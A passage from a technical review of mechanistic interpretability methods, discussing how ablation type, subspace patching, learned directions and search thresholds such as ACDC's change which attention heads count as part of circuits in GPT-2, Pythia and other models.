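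The usual faithfulness formula treats this surplus as an error. It gives the 189 heads gaps of 0.89 and 1.26, which are larger than the gaps for keeping no heads at all (0.69 and 0.95), even though the model can't do the task without any heads. When many outside heads oppose the answer, the sign of the gap is as informative as its size.

The named sets contain 16% of the heads in Qwen, 21% in SmolLM3 (122 heads) and 24% in Llama (163 heads), similar to the 18% in the IOI circuit. On their own, they too match or exceed the intact models. The closest match is Llama with symbol labels, where the margin is 0.03 nats above the intact model's.

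Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that ablating the remaining heads in those layers no longer lowers the margin and that the named groups have the same kind of effect on new prompts. They did not run the completeness test used for IOI, which removes a range of subsets from both the circuit and the model. The closest they came was removing all 189 heads in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The margin fell by 0.61 and 1.00 nats, almost exactly as much as when they removed every head.

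So in that model the outside heads can't do the task alone, and the 189 heads do it better without them. This suggests that the outside heads affect the answer mainly by opposing what the named heads write.

### Six hundred small effects

Heads outside the circuit in layers 0–19 also provide some support for the right answer. When Gao and Gao ablated the 640 heads in those layers one at a time, only one lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats, and 636 changed it by less than 0.02. But with the 79-head circuit in place, ablating all the other heads in those layers together lowered the margin by 0.16 nats with symbol labels and 0.29 with rare words.

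They describe this loss as the sum of six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each. But 0.29 nats divided by 600 is only about half a thousandth of a nat, so if the typical effect is a few thousandths, the effects must overlap or partly cancel. Another passage in the same appendix puts the early layers' contribution at a few hundredths of a nat per head, which would fit the total even less well. An average effect of half a thousandth of a nat is probably too small to measure head by head on their 144 prompts.

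Any threshold on single heads that brought these contributions into the circuit would also bring in nearly every head in the early layers. Gao and Gao instead treat the early layers as the circuit's input, since those layers work out the class of the new sentence. This boundary is reasonable, but it means the circuit leaves out part of the computation by definition, however well the chosen heads perform. With the 189-head circuit, the early layers still account for 0.07 and 0.17 nats.

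Adding up single-head effects can also give the wrong total. In layers 22 and 23, the effects of ablating the unnamed heads one at a time added up to a loss of 0.01 nats with rare-word labels, but ablating them together produced a loss of 0.36 nats. Ablating some of these heads raised the margin when the others were intact, but not when the others were also ablated.

### When contributions cancel

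In the in-context learning circuit, 24 heads in layers 22–34 push against the answer. Gao and Gao call them brakes, and they write against whichever label appeared last in the prompt. Ablating them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. The brakes are still useful because the readers favour recent examples, and without the brakes the model tends to repeat the last label it saw.

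*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) found that opposing heads can hide one another almost completely. (Wang was not part of the IOI study.) A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs that represents a task. Inserting it into another prompt can make the model perform that task without examples. Wang looked for the heads that contribute to these vectors by measuring how much each head's contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples.

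Each prompt contained four pairs of digits, each labeled A or B by a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. In one family of rules, the label depended mostly on size, for instance on whether the two digits added up to more than 7. In the other, it depended on whether the digits' sum was divisible by a certain number. Three Pythia models and two rule families made six combinations.

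Wang assigned each head a role by comparing prompts with the same final pair but different rules. A head was a "writer" if its direct output accounted for at least 5% of the resulting change in the model's preference, and a "canceller" if it pushed at least 5% the other way. Wang's writers push toward the final answer, unlike the writers in Gao and Gao's circuit.

In Pythia-410M, on the rules about size, eight heads supported the answer and six cancelled it. Wang then ablated the groups on 500 new prompts:

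| Heads ablated | Change with zero ablation (nats) | Change with mean ablation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 supporting heads | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| All 14 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

A researcher who zero-ablated all fourteen at once would conclude that they do nothing. The near-perfect balance is partly luck, since mean ablation doesn't reproduce it and zero ablation gave joint changes of −0.05 to −0.07 on five other samples of prompts. The opposition is more robust. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised the model's preference for the right label by 0.13–0.29 nats in all six combinations, and accuracy rose by 2.4–6.8 percentage points.

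Ranking heads by absolute effect doesn't solve the problem. For the rules about size, the twenty heads with the largest absolute effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 supporting heads. For the rules about divisibility, they included 16 of the 27 supporting heads but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. A circuit built from such a ranking would include most of one group and almost none of the other.

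The models performed poorly on these tasks, choosing correctly between two possible answers only 55–61% of the time. Cancellers may matter less in a model that has mastered its task. Wang also reports no comparison with random heads. In Gao and Gao's study, ablating random heads from the brakes' layers raised the margin by 0.22 nats, so some of the improvement from removing a group of cancellers may not be specific to that group.

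### A signal carried mostly by one head

Some behaviours are less widely spread. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The key to the cabinet", the model should prefer "is" to "are", even though other words separate the subject from the verb.

The researchers measure necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the fraction of the model's preference for the right verb form that disappears with mean ablation. Sufficiency is how far the model moves toward the other verb form when they patch in activations from a matching sentence, such as one about "keys". Head 13.7, one of the model's 128 heads, has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% by itself. No other head scores more than about 14% on both. Adding 18 MLP neurons raises necessity to 78% and sufficiency to 83%.

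The signal is also concentrated within the head. Yao and colleagues used training to find the one direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output that best controls the verb. Its necessity and sufficiency were each about 71%. The other 255 dimensions together had slightly negative scores, so they contribute nothing to agreement and may work slightly against it.

Yao and colleagues say that even this circuit is not the complete mechanism, since head 15.2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They chose some of the candidate neurons by hand and did not try to find the best possible circuit. But the circuit leaves out little enough that a short list of components is a useful description.

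Ablating head 13.7 lowers the model's preference for the right verb form by 2.3 nats. In Qwen, the largest effect of any single head on the label task was 0.14. So the limit Gao and Gao found on each head's output is not a general property of transformers. The difference may arise because verb agreement is far more common in training data than made-up labels.

A signal's concentration can vary even for the same task. Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. At the end of training, the leading head's score (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency) ranged from 32% to 88%.

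How many components produce a behaviour can also change within one training run. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 both contributed, with scores of 49% and 31%. At that stage, Yao and colleagues needed about 555 neurons at the subject's position to control half of the behaviour, compared with about 31 at the end. Accuracy was already 99% at the early stage and was 95% at the end, so a researcher could not have told from the model's answers whether few or many components were producing them.

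### Describing a population of heads

Gao and Gao suggest that an account of any behaviour should state, for each step, whether the model concentrates the work in a few heads or sums it over many. For a sum, a list of names is not very informative, because the last head on it may differ little from the first one left off. A study can describe the population instead:

| Population | Layers | What it writes | Effect of the group | Same number of random heads | Left over |
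|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, top 20 (Gao and Gao) | 10–23 | One class direction at the label tokens | 64–92% of the class effect | Reported only for a knockout of six, with no difference | 8–36% |
| Readers, 20 of about 90 (Gao and Gao) | Upper layers | The labels whose class matches | −0.74 nats | +0.02 nats | About 40% of a change of class |
| Brakes, 24 heads (Gao and Gao) | 22–34 | Against the last label | +1.39 nats | +0.22 nats | Not reported |
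| Cancellers, 6 heads in Pythia-410M (Wang) | 10–19 | Against the right label | +0.29 nats | Not reported | Not reported |

The direction needs its own baseline, because any large set of directions will contain part of a vector by chance. Gao and Gao checked whether the two heads that supply the new sentence's class write in directions the readers use for matching. The readers' matching directions contained 64% of what the two heads wrote, compared with 4% for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

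A test of the population's total effect should compare it with random heads from the same layers, on prompts that were not used to select the population. Otherwise, a group of heads chosen for their large effects will look stronger than it is. Reporting supporting and opposing heads separately also helps.

Studies most easily omit the remainder of the signal. Patching in the twenty readers' outputs from a prompt with the opposite classes accounted for about 60% of the resulting change in Qwen, about half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3. A twenty-head cutoff therefore left out a large part of the signal in Qwen and Llama, but apparently none in SmolLM3.

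Gao and Gao give a similar figure for the signal that switches the lookup on. Along its direction, prompts with repeated labels scored about +18 and prompts without repeats about −21. Knocking out the sixteen heads that detect repeats lowered the repeated-label score to about 0, roughly half the way to the score for prompts without repeats. They say they do not know where the other half comes from.

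## Does a patch along a subspace show which heads use it?

Sixteen heads account for only about half of the signal that switches on the lookup in Gao and Gao's circuit. A researcher could find the heads that supply the rest of such a signal by altering only what each head writes into the channel and checking whether the answer changes.

This technique is called subspace patching. Let $o_A$ and $o_B$ be a head's outputs on prompts A and B, and let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the channel. The researcher runs the model on prompt B but replaces the head's output with

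$$o_B + VV^\top(o_A - o_B)$$

Multiplying by $VV^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the channel. After the patch, the head's output has its value from prompt A inside the channel and its value from prompt B everywhere else. If the channel is a single direction $v$, the added term is $(v\cdot o_A - v\cdot o_B)\,v$. The same formula works for the residual stream or the hidden units of an MLP.

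Suppose prompt A is "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" and prompt B is "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". The right answer to both is "Mary", but the name movers must avoid a different position in each. If a patch from A into B moves the answer toward "John", the head seems to send information about position through the channel. This looks like better evidence than overlap in the weights, which shows only that the head could write there. It also looks more specific than patching the whole head, which changes everything the head writes.

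### A pathway that opens only under patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this inference can fail. A patch along a direction changes the output only if the value along that direction differs between the prompts and the output depends on that value. But a direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the prompts and one that affects the output, even though neither carries the information to the output in a normal run.

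They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. The weights from the input $x$ to the units are (1, 0, 1), and the weights from the units to the output are (0, 2, 1). The units therefore have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. Only unit 3 carries $x$ to the output. Unit 1 also varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and unit 2 is connected to the output but dormant, because its value is always 0.

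The table shows the results of patching values from a run on the input 5 into the network's run on the input 1.

| Patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The sum of units 1 and 2 corresponds to the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The value along $v$ is $5/\sqrt2$ in one run and $1/\sqrt2$ in the other, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v = (2, 2, 0)$. Adding 2 to unit 1 doesn't change the output, but adding 2 to unit 2 raises it by 4. Variation in unit 1, which is disconnected, has pushed the dormant unit 2 to a value that no input would give it. This patch can't be distinguished from a patch on unit 3 by the output alone.

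Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found an example in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to IOI. Each MLP in the model has 3,072 hidden units and writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything downstream.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect on the output. Here the desired effect was to make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They also trained a direction this way in the residual stream after layer 8, and computed the direction there to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

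The table gives the interchange accuracy, which is the share of patches that make the model predict the wrong name, and the average percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model has no preference between the names.

| Patched at the end of the prompt | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
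| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Most sensitive direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching all of the MLP's hidden units slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed its disconnected part. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers don't read made little difference.

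Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search on an MLP with random weights and added the change in its output to the real MLP's output. The trained direction had an even larger effect than before. This is strong evidence that such a direction exists because of the MLP's position, regardless of what the MLP has learned. They expect to find one in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

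### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They reproduced the main IOI results, with interchange accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the dispute is mostly about what the results mean.

Wu and colleagues argue that the definition also classifies good explanations as illusions, using unit 3 of the small network as an example. The output depends only on the hidden direction (0, 2, 1). The part of unit 3 that lies along this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is disconnected. When they patched with the connected part alone, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8. This removed 80% of the effect, so the definition would count unit 3 as an illusion even though it is the unit that produces the output.

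The 80% depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues describe a test that patches the subspace spanned by the connected part, which requires a vector of length 1. With that vector, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the loss.

The conclusion about the small network still holds, because the sum of units 1 and 2 also passes the rescaled test. With the unscaled vector, the sum gives an output of 2.6, which is better than unit 3's result. Neither version of the test can identify the unit that the network uses to compute its output.

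The wider argument is that information in a neural network is often spread over many units, and its natural variation will usually include directions that later components ignore, so there is no reason to expect a faithful representation to avoid them. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of their network makes the supposedly illusory direction the working one, alongside a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Calling one description real therefore assumes that the original units are the right way to divide the network. They defend this assumption for trained models, where heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

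Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. An interchange accuracy of 4.2% in a model that gets about 92% of the prompts right looks to them like a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall without changing any answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for instance, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still gives that name the higher probability.

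Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall, training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce. If someone substantiated one of these effects, Wu and colleagues would consider it evidence of latent causal structure in the model.

The objection about training is convincing for the factual recall experiment but not for IOI, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. The low interchange accuracy is also a weaker objection than it seems, because the patch has a large effect for one component even if it rarely changes the answer. The average logit difference on their prompts was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

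Part of the disagreement arises because people are asking different questions, as with the backup heads. Finding a dormant pathway does show something about what a model can be made to do, but it doesn't explain how the model answers ordinary IOI sentences.

### Why single heads can score zero

In an experiment described in the same reply, Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name position separately on each of the twelve heads in layer 8. Each head alone had an interchange accuracy of 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those two together scored less than 20%. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added the other ten heads, which are outside the circuit, and they conclude that all the heads are crucial for carrying the full position information.

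None of those ten heads is in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so this conclusion would change the circuit's boundary substantially. But interchange accuracy counts only the prompts where the answer changes, which can make small contributions look crucial.

In the invented example from earlier, two named heads write 3.0 and 2.5 along a direction and eight outside heads write 0.3 each. Suppose that each head would write the opposite amount if the names were in the other order:

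| Heads patched | Total | Attention to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 0.981 |
| One outside head | 7.3 | 0.975 |
| All eight outside heads | 3.1 | 0.825 |
| The strongest head | 1.9 | 0.721 |
| Both named heads | −3.1 | 0.175 |

Patching any one head doesn't change which name gets more attention, so a score based on that change would be 0% for every head, even the one that supplies 38% of the signal. Patching both named heads together reverses the preference.

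When Wu and colleagues patched layer 8 in the real model, the S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 were still sending the original signal. A small contribution from the other ten heads might have been enough to change the model's answer on some prompts. An interchange accuracy of zero therefore doesn't justify leaving a head out, and a rise in accuracy after adding a head doesn't show how much that head contributes. The trained direction may also exaggerate what the heads normally write.

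### How training inflates an effect

In the IOI results, patching one trained direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. They compare learned directions with whole-state patching, which copies the whole residual stream vector at the same place and requires no training.

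Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each direction. To a first approximation, patching along a unit direction $d$ changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

while copying the whole vector changes it by $w\cdot\Delta$. If researchers divide the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of the separate patches add up to the effect of the whole. So one direction can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

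$$\tfrac12\bigl(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\bigr)$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In an example with two dimensions, $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$. Copying the whole vector changes the output by 1. The halfway direction changes it by about 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to that one changes it by −0.21.

In the three-unit network, patching along the best single direction has 2.08 times the effect of copying all three units. With the inputs 1 and 5, this patch would push the output to about 9.3, although the network outputs 5 when it receives the input 5.

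The formula also shows how an outside head could appear to use a channel even though it normally sends nothing to head 9.9. Suppose the outside head's output changes between the prompts only along a direction that doesn't affect 9.9's attention score. With $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$, copying the head's whole output leaves that score unchanged, but patching along the halfway direction changes it by 0.5.

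The problem disappears if the researcher patches along the direction that the later head reads, which earlier sections called $r$. Then $d$ points the same way as $w$, and the patch changes the score by exactly $w\cdot\Delta$, as much as copying the head's whole output. (This holds while the keys stay fixed and normalisation changes little.)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the inflation across 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained directions with cross-entropy, a standard loss that keeps falling as the desired answer's probability rises. At 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested, patching along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. The excess was typically 14% of the effect of swapping the entire prompt.

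Training each direction to match the effect of whole-state patching, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess and brought the results close to that effect. Testing on new prompts, as Wu and colleagues recommend, didn't solve the problem. On unseen IOI templates with two names, patching the direction trained with cross-entropy at the last layer had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 13 models tested.

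At 4,300 places, patching the learned direction moved the answer although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. The median effect at these places was only 4% of the effect of swapping the prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their unpatched values, the total effect at these places fell by 75%. Patching a learned direction can make a later head attend to a position it would otherwise ignore, so a head that reacts to the patch may not normally read the channel.

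Whole-state patching measures only a net effect, so it can miss heads whose supporting and cancelling effects offset each other. Copying one head's whole output is a better test of that head than copying the whole residual stream. Comparing effect sizes also can't identify the right direction. In the three-unit network, patching the sum of units 1 and 2 has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a problem.

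### The inhibition channel

Merullo and colleagues checked whether the illusion could explain their inhibition channel. When they patched the channel between minimally different IOI sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5% and the interchange accuracy was 35%. They quote corresponding figures of −8% and 0% for the whole MLP in layer 8, and 111.5% and 45.1% for the most sensitive direction in the residual stream.

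The MLP is a weak baseline because it was not expected to carry the signal. The illusory direction inside the MLP is a stronger baseline, and the channel's effect is about twice as large as that direction's. The channel's effect is also below the 123.6% for the whole residual stream, so there is no sign that it is inflated, although the two studies used different sets of prompts.

Merullo and colleagues also took the directions from the weights, without training them to change the answer. On ordinary IOI sentences, the values along these directions are positive or negative depending on which name the model has to avoid, so the channel is not dormant. Removing the components weakened inhibition in normal runs too. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the channel is an illusion.

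The check doesn't show that the channel carries the whole position signal. Wang and colleagues' formula for the logit difference, $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, gives a rough estimate of the effect of a complete reversal. Changing the order of the names reverses the position signal and leaves the name signal alone, so the logit difference should fall by 140%, from 3.30 to −1.32. By that estimate, the patched channel accounts for about 70% of the possible effect. The rest could come from other directions that the S-inhibition heads write along, or from other heads.

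The check also doesn't divide the effect among heads. Merullo and colleagues report one figure for the channel, and they don't specify in their short description whether they patched the outputs of the S-inhibition heads or the residual stream. A patch on the residual stream would also have copied whatever heads outside the circuit had written along the same directions.

### When would a patch justify adding a head?

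The choice of direction matters most, and the safest choice is the direction the later head reads, computed from that head's weights and keys. If researchers train a direction instead, they should train it to match the effect of copying the head's whole output, not to maximize the effect.

They should then measure what the head writes along that direction on ordinary prompts, before patching anything. A head that writes the same amount for both orders of the names can't be sending information about the order. In the MLP, the connected part of the trained direction varied much less between the two orders than the disconnected part, which was one sign that something was wrong.

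If patching along the channel has a larger effect than copying the head's whole output, the excess doesn't count as evidence that the head uses the channel. The head might write two things whose effects cancel, but researchers would have to show that both vary on ordinary prompts and that later heads read both. Freezing the attention of the other later heads shows whether the effect depends on changes the patch makes to that attention.

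We should also test what happens when the head's normal signal is removed from the channel, as head 8.3 shows. Replacing the head's output with scaled versions of its component 8.3.0, as Merullo and colleagues did, changed how 9.9 divided its attention between the names in IOI sentences. But deleting the same component hardly affected 9.9's attention on this task, as described earlier.

Heads with small contributions need the same kind of group test as Gao and Gao's readers, and researchers should report the change in logit difference as well as the number of changed answers. The ten outside heads in layer 8 would be a good place to start. If copying their whole outputs together moved the answer clearly toward the wrong name, and copying ten random heads from nearby layers did not, that would be a good reason to add the layer 8 heads to the circuit as a group.

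## How far do ablation, prompts and threshold move the boundary?

Even if someone ran that group test on the ten outside heads in layer 8, the result would depend on where the copied outputs came from, which later components received them, and how large a change counted as clear. Every attempt to draw a circuit involves choices like these. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six such choices for ablation alone and compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same ones.

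### What replaces the missing head

A head's output can carry several facts at once, and each kind of ablation removes only some of them. Suppose three heads outside the circuit write at the end of an IOI sentence. The first writes that a name should come next, the second that some name has occurred twice, and the third whether the repeated name came first or second.

| Replacement for the head's output | A name comes next | A name is repeated | Which name is repeated |
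|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Average over three-name sentences | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Average over IOI sentences in both orders | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Output from the sentence with the names in the other order | Kept | Kept | Reversed |

Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from three-name sentences, so the first head would look useless in their search even if it greatly helps the model produce a name at all. If the replacements were instead averages over IOI sentences, the second head would look useless too.

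*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recommends zero ablation to anyone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that produces a name. But changing the ablation is probably not enough, because a head that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on the logit difference. Finding such a head also requires a measure that accounts for the rest of the vocabulary.

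The same paper gives an example in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses each token's position in the sequence, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection that carries it is included in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so nothing changes and the connection is left out.

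In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested three search algorithms on this transformer, all of which seemed to make mistakes. The algorithms used resample ablation, but their results were checked against a list of the connections needed under zero ablation. When the list and the algorithms used the same type of ablation, and all three algorithms searched over connections, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

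The type of ablation also matters in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues scored how well their main algorithm, ACDC, separated the connections in the hand-made IOI circuit from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.87 when it replaced activations with those from three-name sentences, but only 0.54 when it replaced them with zeros. Wang and colleagues had used three-name sentences to build the hand-made circuit, so the lower score doesn't show that zero ablation found the wrong connections. Another algorithm scored 0.79 with either replacement, so the effect of ablation type also depends on the search algorithm.

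Mean and resample ablation can also give different results, even when both draw on the same prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance level. Resample-ablating it reduced accuracy to 0%, because the inserted activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model toward that sport.

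In the invented example from earlier sections, zeroing the contribution of the eight outside heads lowers the attention to Mary from 0.981 to 0.940. Replacing their outputs with those from the sentence with the names reversed lowers it to 0.825. Reversing a signal changes the total twice as much as removing it, so it could lift a borderline head over a threshold.

The number of prompts averaged for mean ablation also affects measured faithfulness. Wang and colleagues used about seven for each template, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness kept rising as the average covered more sentences. An average over few sentences probably still contains traces of their particular names. Resample ablation uses one sentence at a time, which may be why it gave lower scores than mean ablation.

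### Heads, connections and positions

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection, or edge, changes what only one component receives. The choice matters for a head that helps the answer through one receiver and harms it through another, as the heads that feed 9.6 seem to do. The total effect of such a head may be close to zero, so a search over heads would drop it, while a search over connections could keep both routes.

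Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. That test leaves all the connections among the chosen heads intact, including those outside the proposed circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a median faithfulness well over 100% when only the proposed connections are kept, at the proposed token positions. This test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. The high score suggests that some of the removed connections normally work against the right answer.

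In other circuits, the extra connections improve accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two tests of circuits in Pythia models. One keeps only the connections that the search selected, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. A list of heads can therefore look sufficient because of connections that the search rejected.

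Token position raises a similar problem. Automated methods often add up a connection's effects over all positions before deciding whether to keep it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, examine what this does to edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^{*} - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

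Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to the input of $v$. The estimate can be positive at one position and negative at another, so a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at the next has a sum of zero and ranks below one that scores 2 at both.

To see how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once by summing their signed scores over positions and once by summing the absolute values. About 17% of the top 1% of connections differed between the two rankings. When they used a single method on different subsets of the data, only about 4% differed.

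Summing absolute values avoids the cancellation but favours connections with small scores at many positions over those with a large score at one. Ranking by the largest score at any position instead changed about another 17% of the top 1%. A head that writes the same weak signal at every token would tend to be included when scores are summed but not when only the largest counts.

Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately at each position. For prompts of different lengths, they divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. On a task about completing years, their circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer connections. Some of that reduction comes from how they count connections, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every position.

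Defining a circuit by token position also complicates its boundary, because the same head can be inside the circuit at one token and outside it at the next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that ablating the IOI circuit's complement at every position gave consistently lower scores than ablating it only at the positions Wang and colleagues specified. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, keeping to the specified positions lowered the score, which suggests that the circuit's heads were important at positions the researchers had left out.

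### Where the cutoff falls

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the incoming connections one at a time with their values from an altered prompt. After each replacement, it measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new output probabilities and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

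ACDC kept nine heads when run with a threshold of $\tau$ = 0.0575 on 50 sentences from a single IOI template. All nine are among the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so ACDC left out the other 17. The ACDC paper is inconsistent about whether the nine include any previous-token heads. At a threshold of 0.00398, about fourteen times lower, ACDC kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections. This larger circuit included the negative name movers and some heads that are not among the 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

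Conmy and colleagues call the additional heads extraneous, but that judgement takes the hand-made circuit as the standard. Their version of that circuit has 1,041 connections, more than twice as many as ACDC kept at the lower threshold, so ACDC removed hundreds of them while keeping heads 9.2 and 11.11. The hand-made circuit could also be improved, since its logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11.

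A threshold can also separate heads that do exactly the same thing. In the invented example, a search like ACDC could use attention to Mary as its measure and a threshold of 0.005. Deleting the first outside head lowers the attention by 0.0030. The next three deletions lower it by 0.0035, 0.0040 and 0.0046, because the curve gets steeper as the total falls. A fifth deletion would lower it by 0.0053, so the search keeps that head and the three after it.

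Four of the eight identical heads end up inside the circuit and four outside, depending only on the order in which the search tested them. A threshold of 0.002 would keep all eight, while 0.01 would remove them all. Removing all eight would worsen the metric by 0.041 in total, about four times the higher threshold, because the search limits the effect of each deletion but not the total. ACDC normally tests later layers and higher-numbered heads first, and the order affected the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' tasks.

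The choice of metric matters most for heads that oppose the answer. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, deleting a negative head's connection counts as an improvement. Conmy and colleagues found that this version did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold. KL divergence penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as for being wrong, but even with this metric ACDC recovered those heads only when the threshold was very low.

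They also tried to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. The circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run, so the search could keep or remove the same connection depending on whether the circuit was above or below its target at that point.

Leaving out components with negative effects can badly distort a circuit's score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit, made of learned features instead of heads, for a type of sentence that invites a wrong first reading. The circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the model's, and the researchers think this is because they probably missed features with negative effects.

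The same paper describes a convention that automatically includes roughly the first quarter of the layers in the circuit. No threshold applies to components in those layers, so leaving them out of the explanation doesn't lower the score. Gao and Gao's decision to treat the early layers as input has the same effect.

In Conmy and colleagues' study of the Python documentation task, the threshold determined whether head 1.2 was in the circuit. The researchers who first described the circuit considered this head helpful but not essential. ACDC left it out at a threshold of 0.095, which kept 34 connections, and included it at 0.005, which kept 258. On average, the smaller circuit gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one, with a logit difference of −1.7. The difference was 0.58 for the larger circuit and 0.48 for the full model. The lower threshold is easier to defend here, though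 it also admitted many connections besides those of head 1.2.

### Choosing heads by where they look

Ablating every head or connection in a large model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers first look for heads with a recognisable attention pattern. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measures how strongly each head attends to the position the pattern predicts, compared with a baseline for other positions. Heads above a cutoff form the candidate circuit. Xu then ablates them as a group and compares the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

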